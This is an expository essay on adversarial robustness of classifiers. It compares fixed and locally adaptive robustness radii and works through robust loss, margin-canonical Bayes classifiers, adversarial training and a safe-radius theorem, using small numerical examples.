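# Locally adaptive robustness radii for adversarial loss functions

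## What does a robustness radius demand of a classifier?

A classifier is a function that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "3" or "7" for an image of a handwritten digit. A robustness radius, written $r$, is a distance around an input within which that label must not change. Researchers introduced these radii because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel what it had labeled correctly. Most work on the subject uses a single radius for every input, whatever the data look like nearby.

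In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. This linear model multiplies each pixel by a learned weight and adds up the results. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images. They then moved every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction pushed the sum toward the wrong digit. The error rate rose to 99%, although people read images altered this much without difficulty.

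If an image has $n$ pixels, the weights have average size $m$, and each pixel moves by $r$, then the sum moves by $rmn$, which grows with the number of pixels even if $r$ stays the same. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a shift of 0.25 in each one moves the sum as far as switching 196 pixels of average weight from blank to full ink. Deep networks fail in the same way. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that a convolutional network trained on MNIST fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under a one-step attack of this kind with shifts of up to 0.3.

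### The 0/1 loss and the robust loss

We need a model of where examples come from to say exactly what went wrong. An input $x$ is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, with one dimension per pixel value for images, and $y$ is its true label, which for simplicity is either 0 or 1. The data distribution $P$ assigns probabilities to pairs $(x,y)$, and each training or test example is drawn independently from it. The support of the distribution is the part of the input space where $P$ puts probability. For images this part is small, since nearly all combinations of pixel values look like static.

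The 0/1 loss of a classifier $h$ on an example is

$$\ell^{0/1}(h,x,y)=\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Its expected value over $P$ is the ordinary error rate. The robust loss at radius $r$ is

$$\ell^{r}(h,x,y)=\mathbb{1}[\exists z\in B_r(x): h(z)\neq y],$$

where $B_r(x)$ is the ball of all points at distance less than $r$ from $x$. One wrongly labelled point anywhere in the ball is enough to make the loss 1, however unlikely that point is to occur in nature. What "distance" means is a further choice. Work on images mostly uses the $\ell_\infty$ distance, the largest change to any single coordinate, which makes the ball a box; the $\ell_2$ distance is the familiar straight-line one.

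A robust loss of 1 has two possible causes. The classifier may mislabel $x$ itself, since $x$ belongs to its own ball. Or it may label $x$ correctly and label some nearby point differently, in which case $x$ lies in what Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, call the margin area of $h$:

$$\mathrm{mar}_h^r=\{x : \exists z\in B_r(x),\ h(z)\neq h(x)\}.$$

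The true label does not appear in this formula. The margin area is a strip along the classifier's decision boundary, reaching a distance $r$ to either side, and one can draw it without knowing whether the classifier is any good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, had already split robust error into a "natural" error and a "boundary" error. Because an input can be both mislabelled and close to the boundary, the sum comes out right only if the second term leaves out the inputs that the first has already counted:

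$$\mathbb{E}[\ell^r]=\Pr[h(x)\neq y]+\Pr[h(x)=y \text{ and } x\in\mathrm{mar}_h^r].$$

For a given classifier, the first term is the same at every radius, and the second never decreases as $r$ grows. Every classifier that uses both labels has a decision boundary and therefore a margin area, and its robust loss depends on how much of the data falls in that area.

The radius $r$ demanded of a classifier is distinct from the radius it achieves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines the local robust radius of a classifier at $x$ as the distance from $x$ to the nearest point with a different predicted label. An input is in the margin area exactly when this distance is smaller than $r$. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) defines astuteness as the share of examples that a classifier labels correctly throughout the region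 in which it must be robust. When these regions are balls of radius $r$, astuteness is one minus the expected robust loss.

### Optimal classifiers and consistent learners

Label noise means that the same input can occur with different labels. For example, a smudged stroke may be a 1 on one occasion and a 7 on another, and no classifier can be right both times. $\mu(x)$ denotes the probability that the label is 1 given the input $x$. The distribution has deterministic labels if each input has only one possible label, meaning that $\mu(x)$ is always 0 or 1.

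A Bayes classifier has the lowest possible expected 0/1 loss on $P$. It predicts 1 where $\mu(x) > 1/2$, 0 where $\mu(x) < 1/2$, and either label where $\mu(x) = 1/2$. If labels are deterministic, its error rate is zero. Label noise causes it to err at $x$ with probability $\min(\mu(x), 1-\mu(x))$, which no classifier can reduce.

A robust-Bayes classifier, also called an adversarial Bayes classifier, has the lowest possible expected robust loss at a given radius. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, point out that it cannot be found by choosing the best label for each point separately, because the robust loss at $x$ depends on the labels of all the points in the ball around $x$. Changing the label of one point $z$ can alter the loss at every input within distance $r$ of $z$, so one has to consider all the labels together.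 It is not obvious that a best labeling exists, since there could instead be an endless series of slightly better ones, but their paper gives general conditions under which it does. Even then, it may differ from the Bayes classifier, and at a badly chosen radius the two can disagree on half of the data.

Neither optimum is available to someone who has only a finite set of examples. A learner is a method that takes in a training set $S$ and returns a classifier $A(S)$. It is consistent if its expected loss approaches the lowest possible value as the training set grows. In full, for every distribution under consideration and every $\epsilon,\delta>0$ there is a sample size beyond which

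$$\Pr_{S\sim P^n}\big[\mathcal{L}_P(A(S))\le \mathcal{L}_P^{*}+\epsilon\big]\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_P$ is the expected loss and $\mathcal{L}_P^{*}$ its lowest possible value. The required sample size may depend on $P$, so the property gives no promise about any particular training set. It is also relative to a loss. A learner that is consistent for the 0/1 loss approaches the error rate of the Bayes classifier, and one that is consistent for the robust loss approaches the robust loss of the robust-Bayes classifier.

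### Labels where there are no data

The definition of the Bayes classifier doesn't specify labels for points outside the support of the data, which does no harm under the 0/1 loss but considerable harm under the robust loss. Suppose that inputs are points on a line. Half of all examples have label 0 and are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other half have label 1 and are spread evenly between 3 and 4. Classifiers that switch from label 0 to label 1 at 1.1, 2 or 2.9 all make no errors, so all three are Bayes classifiers. They differ only on points between 1 and 3, which are outside the support and contribute nothing to the expected 0/1 loss.

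At a radius of 0.5, these classifiers are no longer equally good. With the switch at 1.1, the inputs between 0.6 and 1 lie in the margin area. They carry a fifth of the total probability, so the expected robust loss is 0.2, compared with zero when the switch is at 2. The losses differ because the ball around an input can reach regions without data, and the robust loss depends on the labels there even though accuracy does not constrain them. The problem is worse where the data lie on a thin surface inside a much larger space, as many researchers suppose natural images do. Accuracy then constrains the labels only on the surface, and almost every point of every ball lies off it.

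One natural way to fill the gap is to let each class spread outward until it meets the other. Let $\mathcal{X}^0$ be the region of the support where Bayes classifiers give label 0 and $\mathcal{X}^1$ the region where they give label 1, each together with its edge. The margin-canonical Bayes classifier gives a point outside the support the label of whichever region is nearer:

$$h^{*}(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x \text{ is closer to } \mathcal{X}^1 \text{ than to } \mathcal{X}^0,\\ 0 & \text{if } x \text{ is closer to } \mathcal{X}^0 \text{ than to } \mathcal{X}^1,\end{cases}$$

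with ties broken arbitrarily. On the line above it switches at 2, halfway across the gap. A point in the support is at distance zero from its own region and keeps its Bayes label, so the extension costs no accuracy. To construct this classifier exactly, however, one would have to know the distribution.

Two 2021 papers independently defined this classifier. Chowdhury and Urner, who call it "margin-canonical", published a longer version of their work as *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022). Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri call it the neighborhood preserving Bayes optimal classifier. The definitions differ only in borderline cases. Chowdhury and Urner assume that inputs with $\mu(x)$ exactly one half have probability zero, while Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri assign such inputs, and all ties, to the positive class. Both pairs wanted a standard for how much robustness a distribution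 permits around each input, and used it to argue against a single radius for all inputs.

### Training at a fixed radius

The usual way of making a neural network robust is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues put in the form that later work has mostly followed. With $\theta$ for the parameters of the network and $\delta$ for a perturbation of the input, the aim is to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

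The inner maximum is an attack, which finds the perturbation within the radius that most increases the loss. The outer minimum is training, which finds the parameters with the lowest loss under that attack. $L$ is a smooth substitute for the 0/1 loss, such as cross-entropy, because minimising the robust loss directly is computationally intractable. The radius $r$ is a constant that, according to Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, the practitioner typically sets before training.

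In practice, projected gradient descent approximates the inner maximum. Starting from a random point in the box around a training image, the algorithm computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and brings any pixel that has left the box back into it. After a few rounds, training updates the network using the altered image with its original label. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a radius of 8, with pixel values running from 0 to 255. Their network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under a stronger attack of twenty steps at the same radius. A network of the same family reached 95.2% on unaltered images with ordinary training.

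Accuracy measured under attack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, since a search that finds no harmful perturbation may have missed one. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) therefore tests submitted networks with a standard set of four attacks and ranks them by the share of images on which all four fail. Its public leaderboards also use fixed radii of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 under the $\ell_\infty$ distance and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) describes the CIFAR-10 task as the most commonly reported and disputes that perturbations of this size are realistic.

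The radius 8/255 is Mądry's radius of 8 expressed on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, so the smallest difference it can record is 1/255. A radius of 8/255 therefore allows every colour value of every pixel to change at once by up to eight levels, about 3% of the full range. Such changes are hard to see. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) limits its later experiments to shifts of at most 16 levels because people perceive these as slight noise, if at all. However, its images came from ImageNet and are far more detailed than those in CIFAR-10.

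Croce and colleagues took their radii from earlier literature, on the understanding that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball around every natural input. That a change is hard to see therefore does not make 8/255 the right radius. The condition depends on the data and already leads to different radii for different data sets. For the nearly black-and-white digits of MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 0.3, which is almost ten times as large as 8/255. The condition also puts an upper limit on the radius, since an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey. Zhao accordingly treats the choice of distance and radius as part of the modelling assumptions. But classes can be far apart in one region of a data set and close together in another, and a single radius for the whole set does not account for this.

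Should the robustness radius be the same for all inputs, or should it vary with the distance between classes around each input? If it should vary, how can a learner set it from a finite sample, and how does varying it affect accuracy and robustness?

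## Why should the radius differ from place to place?

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri argue that no single radius can suit every input, and illustrate this with three clusters. A positive cluster, A, lies beside a negative cluster, B, and another positive cluster, C, lies far from both. A large radius makes the balls around A and B intersect, which lowers accuracy, but a small radius gives C less protection than it could have.

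### Both failures in numbers

In a numerical version of this example, each cluster is a single point on a line. A is at 0, has label 1 and contains 20% of the examples. B is at 1, has label 0 and contains 40%. C is at 9, has label 1 and contains 40%. A classifier that switches from label 1 to label 0 at 0.5, and back to label 1 at 5, makes no errors. It is also the margin-canonical Bayes classifier, because both switches are halfway between neighbouring clusters.

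At radius 2, the ball around A runs from −2 to 2 and the ball around B from −1 to 3. A robust loss of zero requires label 1 throughout A's ball and label 0 throughout B's. The balls overlap, so every classifier fails at A, B or both. The error-free classifier fails at both and has an expected robust loss of 0.6. A classifier that gives label 0 to everything below 5 fails only at A, and its robust loss of 0.2 is the lowest possible at this radius. However, it mislabels every example in A even without an attack. Minimising the robust loss at radius 2 therefore lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points, even though an error-free classifier exists.

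Intersecting balls do not always force errors. At a radius of 0.8, a classifier can give label 0 to points between 0.2 and 1.8 and label 1 to all others. It labels all three clusters correctly, but a shift of just over 0.2 can change its label at A. Its robust loss is 0.2, the same as that of the classifier that mislabels A outright, so minimizing the loss does not favor the accurate one. Once the radius exceeds 1, the distance between A and B, every classifier with the lowest robust loss makes errors.

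A radius of 0.5 avoids these problems, because the balls around A and B then touch without intersecting. But the robust loss is now zero both for the classifier with its second switch at 5 and for one with its second switch at 8.5. At C, a shift of just over 0.5 can change the output of the classifier that switches at 8.5, while no shift of less than 4 changes the output of the one that switches at 5. The radius should therefore be at most 0.5 at A and B, but it could be as large as 4 at C.

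If the radius can vary, it can be 0.5 at A and B and 4 at C, and the error-free classifier meets all three demands. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri stop using balls. Their robustness region around an input consists of all points closer to that input than to any input whose more likely label is different or whose two labels are equally likely. B's region runs from 0.5 to 5, extending 0.5 in one direction and 4 in the other. They prove that the astuteness of the margin-canonical Bayes classifier over these regions equals the accuracy of a Bayes classifier. They also prove that no equally accurate classifier can be robust on strictly larger regions around every input. Such a classifier can still be robust on a larger region around some inputs. For example, moving the second switch from 5 to 3 gives C two more units of room and takes them away from B.

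### Robustness that follows the data

Chowdhury and Urner come to the same view by arguing that a classifier's changes of label should be judged against the process that generates the data. An accurate classifier has to change its label where the correct label changes within a short distance, and it would be odd to count that as a defect, but it should not change its label where the data distribution gives no reason to. Formally, a classifier should keep its label throughout a ball around an input whenever the margin-canonical Bayes classifier does so. They want a predictor that is "everywhere as robust as possible", which means a smaller radius than usual in crowded regions and a larger one elsewhere.

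Their example has four points in the plane. The left pair is $(-1, 0.9)$ with label 0 and $(-1, 1.1)$ with label 1, and the right pair is $(1, 0.9)$ with label 0 and $(1, 2)$ with label 1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 separates the labels and is optimal for the robust loss at any radius up to 0.1. On the left, no boundary can do better, since the points are only 0.2 apart. On the right, the points are 1.1 apart, but the boundary passes 0.1 above the lower one. A boundary that rose to a height of 1.45 on that side would be 0.55 from each point. The robust loss at radius 0.1 is zero for both boundaries. This distribution has deterministic labels and a clear gap between the classes, so the objection to a single radius holds even when that radius is small enough not to reduce accuracy.

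Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) make the same case for images in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*. They say that the ball of radius 8 (on the scale from 0 to 255) around one CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird contains images of deer. A network that kept the label "bird" throughout the ball would misclassify such deer at test time. Other photographs, including one of a deer, can be changed by well over 8 without looking like anything else. They conclude that the usual radius is too large for some images and needlessly small for others. This example does not show how common the problem is, which depends on the measured distances between classes.

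### The attacker's budget does not depend on the data

An attacker who can alter every pixel of an image by eight levels can still do so when the image resembles one from another class. An adaptive loss can therefore mislead a defender who wants to know how often the attack will succeed. If B in the example moves from 1 to 0.01, almost touching A, the local radius at both points falls to 0.005. The margin-canonical Bayes classifier still has an adaptive loss of zero, but a shift of 0.006 now makes it misclassify 60% of examples.

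The fullest argument for a fixed budget is in Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They ask that every proposed defence come with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because scientific claims must be falsifiable and a robustness claim without a threat model is often either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, a single successful attack with an $\ell_2$ shift below 1.5 refutes the claim that a defence withstands shifts of up to 1.5. With a local radius, refuting the claim would first require knowing how far the attacked image lies from the other classes, which depends on a distribution that nobody fully knows. Chowdhury and Urner acknowledge that their adaptive robust loss cannot simply be estimated from a sample, since it depends on the Bayes classifier as well as on the example. They propose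 an empirical substitute that uses distances between training examples.

A shared budget also makes results comparable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that attack success rates cannot be compared directly across threat models. Croce and colleagues could rank more than 120 evaluations only because each of their leaderboards uses one radius. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note with some regret that research on attacks against language models has no counterpart to the fixed ball. They call robustness within such a ball necessary but not sufficient, and credit it with allowing quantitative comparisons between methods.

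The argument from comparability is weaker than the argument from the attacker's ability. Chowdhury and Urner's radii depend on the data and not on the classifier, so one could compute them once for a test set and use them to evaluate every model. Comparability is lost only if each model has its own radii, as when a training method sets them according to how well the network is doing.

### Where the errors fall

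Defenders of local radii reply that the fixed budget sets an impossible requirement. In the example, no classifier is both accurate and robust at A and B at a radius of 2. Requiring robustness there only determines which inputs the errors fall on.

Pairing inputs gives a lower bound on the expected robust loss of any classifier. If labels are deterministic, examples of label 1 can be matched with examples of label 0 wherever their balls intersect, using each unit of probability at most once. At least one example in each pair has a robust loss of 1, because the classifier can give only one label to a point that lies in both balls. In the example, A has 20% of the probability, and all of it can be matched with half of B. The expected robust loss is therefore at least 0.2, and the classifier that has a robust loss of 1 only on A attains this bound. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from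 Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, 2019) generalises the idea by showing that the optimal transport of one class's distribution onto the other's, under a suitable cost function, determines the minimum loss of any classifier under attack. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) derives further bounds that depend on the geometry of the classes and not on the classifier.

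Some errors are unavoidable, as the reply says, but it matters where they occur. Suppose that an attacker with a budget of 2 alters a share $q$ of all inputs. The error-free classifier then errs on $0.6q$ of them, because every attack on A or B succeeds. The classifier that gives up A errs on 0.2, whether or not there is an attack. The two error rates are equal at $q = 1/3$, so the error-free classifier is better if attacks are rarer than this, and the one that gives up A is better if they are more common. An adaptive loss favours accuracy regardless of how often attacks occur, while a fixed robust loss in effect treats every input as if it were under attack.

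The two sides also disagree, I think without always noticing, about what the radius represents. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) say that a limit on perturbations has two roles. It reflects practical constraints, such as the attacker's need to go unnoticed, and it makes the test meaningful, since an attacker without limits can get past almost any defence. Whether a viewer notices a change has little to do with how close the other class is, so a radius chosen for this reason should stay the same where classes are close together. But Rando and colleagues describe the norm ball for images as a proxy for visual similarity, needed because replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack. Carlini and colleagues likewise say that the usual definition of an adversarial example assumes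 that small changes do not alter the true class. If that is the reason for the limit, the radius should shrink wherever a smaller change can alter the true class.

<br>

Both sides leave questions unanswered. Carlini and colleagues accept that a suitable distance and radius may vary a great deal from task to task, but do not say why the radius should be constant within a task. They also call the norm-bounded attacker "highly limited" and a poor match for real threats, but defend it by arguing that a classifier that fails against it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. A radius that follows the data, meanwhile, does not help someone who must protect the inputs in A and B even at lower accuracy. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri leave open whether another formulation could balance the two better. The data also do not determine the true label of a point between the clusters,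 such as 0.6. Giving it B's label because B is nearer is a convention that depends on the choice of distance.

### Describing the attacker and setting a training target

Separating two uses of the radius resolves much of the conflict. When the radius describes the attacks a classifier will face, the defender should not reduce it just because the data are difficult to classify robustly. But any radius is legitimate in training if it produces a good classifier, so one can train with local radii and then test at a fixed radius.

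Balaji and colleagues trained two ResNet-50s, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet, one with a fixed radius of 16/255 and the other with a separate radius for each image, and attacked both at several stated budgets. Local radii raised accuracy on unaltered images from 50.99% to 62.71% and accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 49.11% to 54.63%, but lowered accuracy under attack at 16/255 from 35.82% to 22.72%. The attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error, so the accuracies under attack probably overstate the robustness of both networks. Which network is the better choice depends on the expected attack budget, and a score based only on each image's own radius would not have shown this.

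Other reasons to vary the training radius have little to do with the geometry of the classes. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) describes a "robustness cliff", a sharp drop in robustness when the attacker's budget slightly exceeds the one used in training. To address this, the paper starts each training attack at a small radius and enlarges it step by step until the attack succeeds or the radius reaches a maximum. This extends robustness beyond a single threshold while limiting the harm from "impossible" adversarial examples. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) argues that a uniform radius may not yield the best robustness, because attacks at the same radius raise the network's loss more on examples where it is already high.

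A robustness test can measure how far each input lies from the classifier's decision boundary instead of fixing a budget in advance. Carlini and colleagues list the average or median of this distance as a common measure of robustness. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) prefers the distance to accuracy at one rigid budget, partly because it identifies the inputs that are easiest to attack. But the average can mislead. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) studies classifiers that take a vote over many noisy copies of an input, which gives a radius within which the label provably stays the same. The average of these radii, counting misclassified inputs as zero, can be arbitrarily large for a classifier that always gives the same answer, if it uses enough noisy copies.

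The certified radius grows fastest on inputs that are already easy. With noise of standard deviation 1, raising the share of correct votes from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the radius from 2.3 to 3.0, as large a gain as raising the share from zero to 76%. Sun and colleagues found that training methods with better average radii did worse on hard images than plain training with noise. They reached the best average then reported on CIFAR-10 by discarding hard images and concentrating on easy ones. Chowdhury and Urner's adaptive loss does not have this flaw, because a constant classifier still fails on every input of the other class and the loss gives no credit for distance beyond the local radius.

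Reporting the whole distribution of distances avoids the problem too. For the error-free classifier in the three-cluster example, 60% of inputs lie 0.5 from the boundary and 40% lie 4 from it. A defender can then see that an attacker with a budget of 0.4 can defeat none of the inputs, one with a budget of 2 can defeat 60%, and one with a budget of 5 can defeat them all.

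## How can too large a radius set consistent learners against the optimal classifier?

In the three-cluster example, every classifier with the lowest robust loss at a radius of 2 mislabels all of cluster A. A learner that is consistent for the robust loss approaches such a classifier as its training set grows, so the errors on A become more certain.

In this literature, "consistent" can also describe a loss rather than a learner. Training replaces the robust loss with a smooth surrogate such as cross-entropy. A surrogate is consistent if every sequence of classifiers that minimizes the expected surrogate loss in the limit also minimizes the expected value of the loss it replaces. With an inconsistent surrogate, a learner can end up with a poor robust loss even with unlimited data. In the three-cluster example, by contrast, the learner can reach the lowest possible robust loss and still produce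 an inaccurate classifier.

### When the two losses have the same minimum

Let $\mathcal{L}^{0/1}(h)$ and $\mathcal{L}^{r}(h)$ be the expected 0/1 loss and the expected robust loss of a classifier $h$, and let $\mathcal{L}^{B}$ and $\mathcal{L}^{rB}$ be their lowest possible values. Every input belongs to its own ball, so $\mathcal{L}^{r}(h)\ge\mathcal{L}^{0/1}(h)$ for every $h$, and $\mathcal{L}^{rB}\ge\mathcal{L}^{B}$. Chowdhury and Urner prove that the two minima are equal exactly when some Bayes classifier has a margin area of probability zero.

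One direction is immediate. If a Bayes classifier's margin area has probability zero, its robust loss equals its 0/1 loss, $\mathcal{L}^B$, and no classifier can have a lower robust loss.

For the other direction, suppose that the margin area of every Bayes classifier has positive probability. At an input in the margin area the robust loss is always 1, because the classifier uses both labels within the ball and one of them must be wrong. The 0/1 loss of a Bayes classifier at the same input is at most 1/2 on average. For any Bayes classifier $h^B$ this gives

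$$\mathcal{L}^{r}(h^B)-\mathcal{L}^{B}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[x\in \mathrm{mar}^r_{h^B}]\,\max(\mu(x),1-\mu(x))\big]\ \ge\ \tfrac12\Pr[x\in \mathrm{mar}^r_{h^B}]>0.$$

A classifier that is not a Bayes classifier has a 0/1 loss above $\mathcal{L}^B$, and its robust loss is at least as high. Every classifier therefore has a robust loss above $\mathcal{L}^B$, but the robust losses of a sequence of classifiers could still come arbitrarily close to it. To rule this out, the proof requires a robust-Bayes classifier to exist. Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, report that earlier work established this for open balls.

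When the minima coincide, a learner that is consistent for the robust loss is also consistent for the 0/1 loss, because its 0/1 loss never exceeds its robust loss. The converse does not hold, because the theorem requires only that some Bayes classifier have an empty margin, and a learner that is consistent for the 0/1 loss may return a different Bayes classifier. For example, on the line with a gap between 1 and 3, the classifier that switches at 1.1 is perfectly accurate but has a robust loss of 0.2 at radius 0.5.

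### Two points with opposite labels

The smallest example of a conflict has two inputs at distance $d$, $x_0$ with label 0 and $x_1$ with label 1, each with probability 1/2. Chowdhury and Urner use this example for radii larger than $d$; smaller radii behave differently. They say that Zhang and colleagues had published a very similar construction.

If $r$ is at most $d/2$, the two open balls do not overlap. A classifier can then label one ball 0 and the other 1, so the lowest robust loss is zero. Every classifier that attains this loss labels both points correctly.

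If $r$ is more than $d/2$ but at most $d$, the balls overlap and no classifier can be robust at both points, so the lowest robust loss is 1/2. A constant classifier attains this loss because it is robust at one point and wrong at the other. A classifier that assigns label 0 to the whole ball around $x_0$ and label 1 everywhere else also attains it. Since $x_1$ lies outside that ball, this second classifier labels both points correctly and fails only under attack at $x_1$. The two classifiers therefore have the same robust loss, although their error rates without an attack are 1/2 and 0.

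If $r$ is more than $d$, each ball contains the other point, so a classifier that is robust at $x_0$ must also give label 0 to $x_1$. The lowest robust loss is still 1/2, but now every classifier that attains it mislabels one of the points.

| Radius | Lowest robust loss | 0/1 loss of the robust-Bayes classifiers | Lowest robust loss of any Bayes classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r\le d/2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
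| $d/2<r\le d$ | 1/2 | 0 or 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $r>d$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The regret of a classifier is its expected loss minus the lowest possible expected loss. For $r>d$, every classifier has a robust loss of either 1/2 or 1, so any classifier with regret below 1/2 on the robust loss attains the minimum. A learner that is consistent for the robust loss therefore returns, with probability approaching 1, a classifier that mislabels half of the data and has a regret of 1/2 on the 0/1 loss. A learner that is consistent for the 0/1 loss eventually labels both points correctly, which gives it a robust loss of 1 and a regret of 1/2 on that loss. No learner can therefore be consistent for both losses on this distribution.

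In the middle range, the outcome depends on the learner. One that breaks ties in favor of accuracy can be consistent for both losses. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, switches labels halfway between the two points. When $r$ exceeds $d/2$, both balls cross this midpoint, so the classifier has a robust loss of 1 and a robust regret of 1/2. A classifier that switches closer to one of the points could avoid this regret and be just as accurate.

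These borders assume open balls. Some of the theory uses closed balls, which include points at distance exactly $r$. With closed balls, a radius of exactly $d/2$ belongs to the middle range and a radius of exactly $d$ to the last one.

### Two classes that touch

*Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Kim and Wang, 2022) gives an example in which the data fill a region instead of lying at two isolated points, and the damage grows gradually with the radius. Inputs with label 0 are spread evenly over the left half of a unit square, and those with label 1 over the right half. Labels are deterministic, so the Bayes classifier switches at $x_1=0.5$ and makes no errors. However, there is no gap between the classes, so the classifier's margin area has positive probability at every radius.

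Suppose 60% of examples have label 1 and the radius is 0.1. A vertical strip of width 0.1 contains 8% of all examples if it lies in the left half and 12% if it lies in the right half. The Bayes classifier is not robust on the two strips next to its boundary, so its robust loss is 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.20.

Moving the boundary to 0.4 protects every input in the right half, since they are all now at least 0.1 from the boundary. The classifier fails on all label 0 inputs between 0.3 and 0.5, which make up 16% of the data, so its robust loss is 0.16. It mislabels those between 0.4 and 0.5 even without an attack, so its 0/1 loss is 0.08. It labels those between 0.3 and 0.4 correctly unless they are attacked, while the Bayes classifier would label them correctly even under attack.

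No other classifier has a robust loss below 0.16. This follows from the pairing argument used for the three clusters, since one can match every label 0 input between 0.3 and 0.5 with a label 1 input less than 0.2 away.

Kim and Wang give the general formulas. If $p>1/2$ is the probability of label 1 and $r$ is below 1/4, the robust optimum has a 0/1 loss of $2(1-p)r$, while the Bayes classifier has a 0/1 loss of zero. The robust optimum's robust loss is lower than the Bayes classifier's by $(4p-2)r$. For $p=0.6$ and $r=0.1$, the robust optimum loses 8 percentage points of accuracy and gains 4 points of robust accuracy. The tradeoff gets worse as the classes become more equal in size. With $p=0.51$ and the same $r$, the robust optimum loses 9.8 points and gains 0.4.

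A learner that is consistent for the robust loss converges to these values rather than to zero errors. Kim and Wang call the Bayes classifier's failures near its boundary "reasonable gullibility" and propose an adversary that is not allowed to push an input across that boundary.

### The margin rate and a safe radius

In both examples the damage depends on how much of the data lies close to the boundary of the Bayes classifier. Chowdhury and Urner measure this with the margin rate,

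$$\Phi_P(r)=\Pr\big[x\in \mathrm{mar}^{r}_{h^{*}}\big],$$

where $h^{*}$ is the margin-canonical Bayes classifier. This function never decreases as $r$ grows. For the two points it is 0 up to $d/2$ and 1 beyond. In the touching-classes example it is $2r$ for radii up to 1/2, whatever the value of $p$. For the three clusters it is 0 up to a radius of 0.5, then 0.6 up to a radius of 4, and 1 after that. If the margin rate is zero at some positive radius, Chowdhury and Urner call the distribution strongly separable.

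The margin rate falls to zero as $r$ does only if the boundary itself has probability zero, which is usual but not guaranteed, so their further claim that the rate always falls to zero needs this assumption. Suppose that the point 0 has label 0 and probability 1/2, and that the points 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have label 1 and share the remaining probability. Every ball around 0 contains points with label 1, so the margin rate is at least 1/2 for every positive radius.

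Chowdhury and Urner's Theorem 1 states that a radius is safe if its margin rate is small. If $\Phi_P(r)\le\epsilon$, then every robust-Bayes classifier $h^{rB}$ satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}^{0/1}(h^{rB})\le\mathcal{L}^{B}+\epsilon,$$

and the margin-canonical Bayes classifier satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}^{r}(h^{*})\le\mathcal{L}^{rB}+\epsilon.$$

With deterministic labels, the two classifiers also disagree on at most $\epsilon$ of the data.

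The proof is one chain of inequalities:

$$\mathcal{L}^{B}\ \le\ \mathcal{L}^{rB}\ \le\ \mathcal{L}^{r}(h^{*})\ \le\ \mathcal{L}^{B}+\Phi_P(r)\ \le\ \mathcal{L}^{B}+\epsilon.$$

The first inequality holds because the robust loss is never below the 0/1 loss, and the second because $\mathcal{L}^{rB}$ is a minimum. The third holds because the robust loss of $h^*$ can exceed its 0/1 loss only in its margin area. All the quantities in the chain thus lie within $\epsilon$ of each other, which proves the bound on $h^*$. The bound on $h^{rB}$ follows because its 0/1 loss is at most its robust loss, $\mathcal{L}^{rB}$. With deterministic labels, $\mathcal{L}^B$ is zero, so $h^*$ makes no errors and $h^{rB}$ can differ from it only on the data that $h^{rB}$ mislabels, which is at most $\epsilon$ of the total.

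By the theorem, if a learner is consistent for the robust loss at a radius with margin rate at most $\epsilon$, its 0/1 loss is at most $\mathcal{L}^B+\epsilon$ in the limit. A learner that is consistent for the 0/1 loss has no matching guarantee for its robust loss, because the theorem bounds the robust loss of $h^{*}$ but not that of every accurate classifier. For example, with two points and a tiny radius, a classifier that gives label 1 to $x_1$ alone and label 0 to everything else makes no errors, but its robust loss is 1/2.

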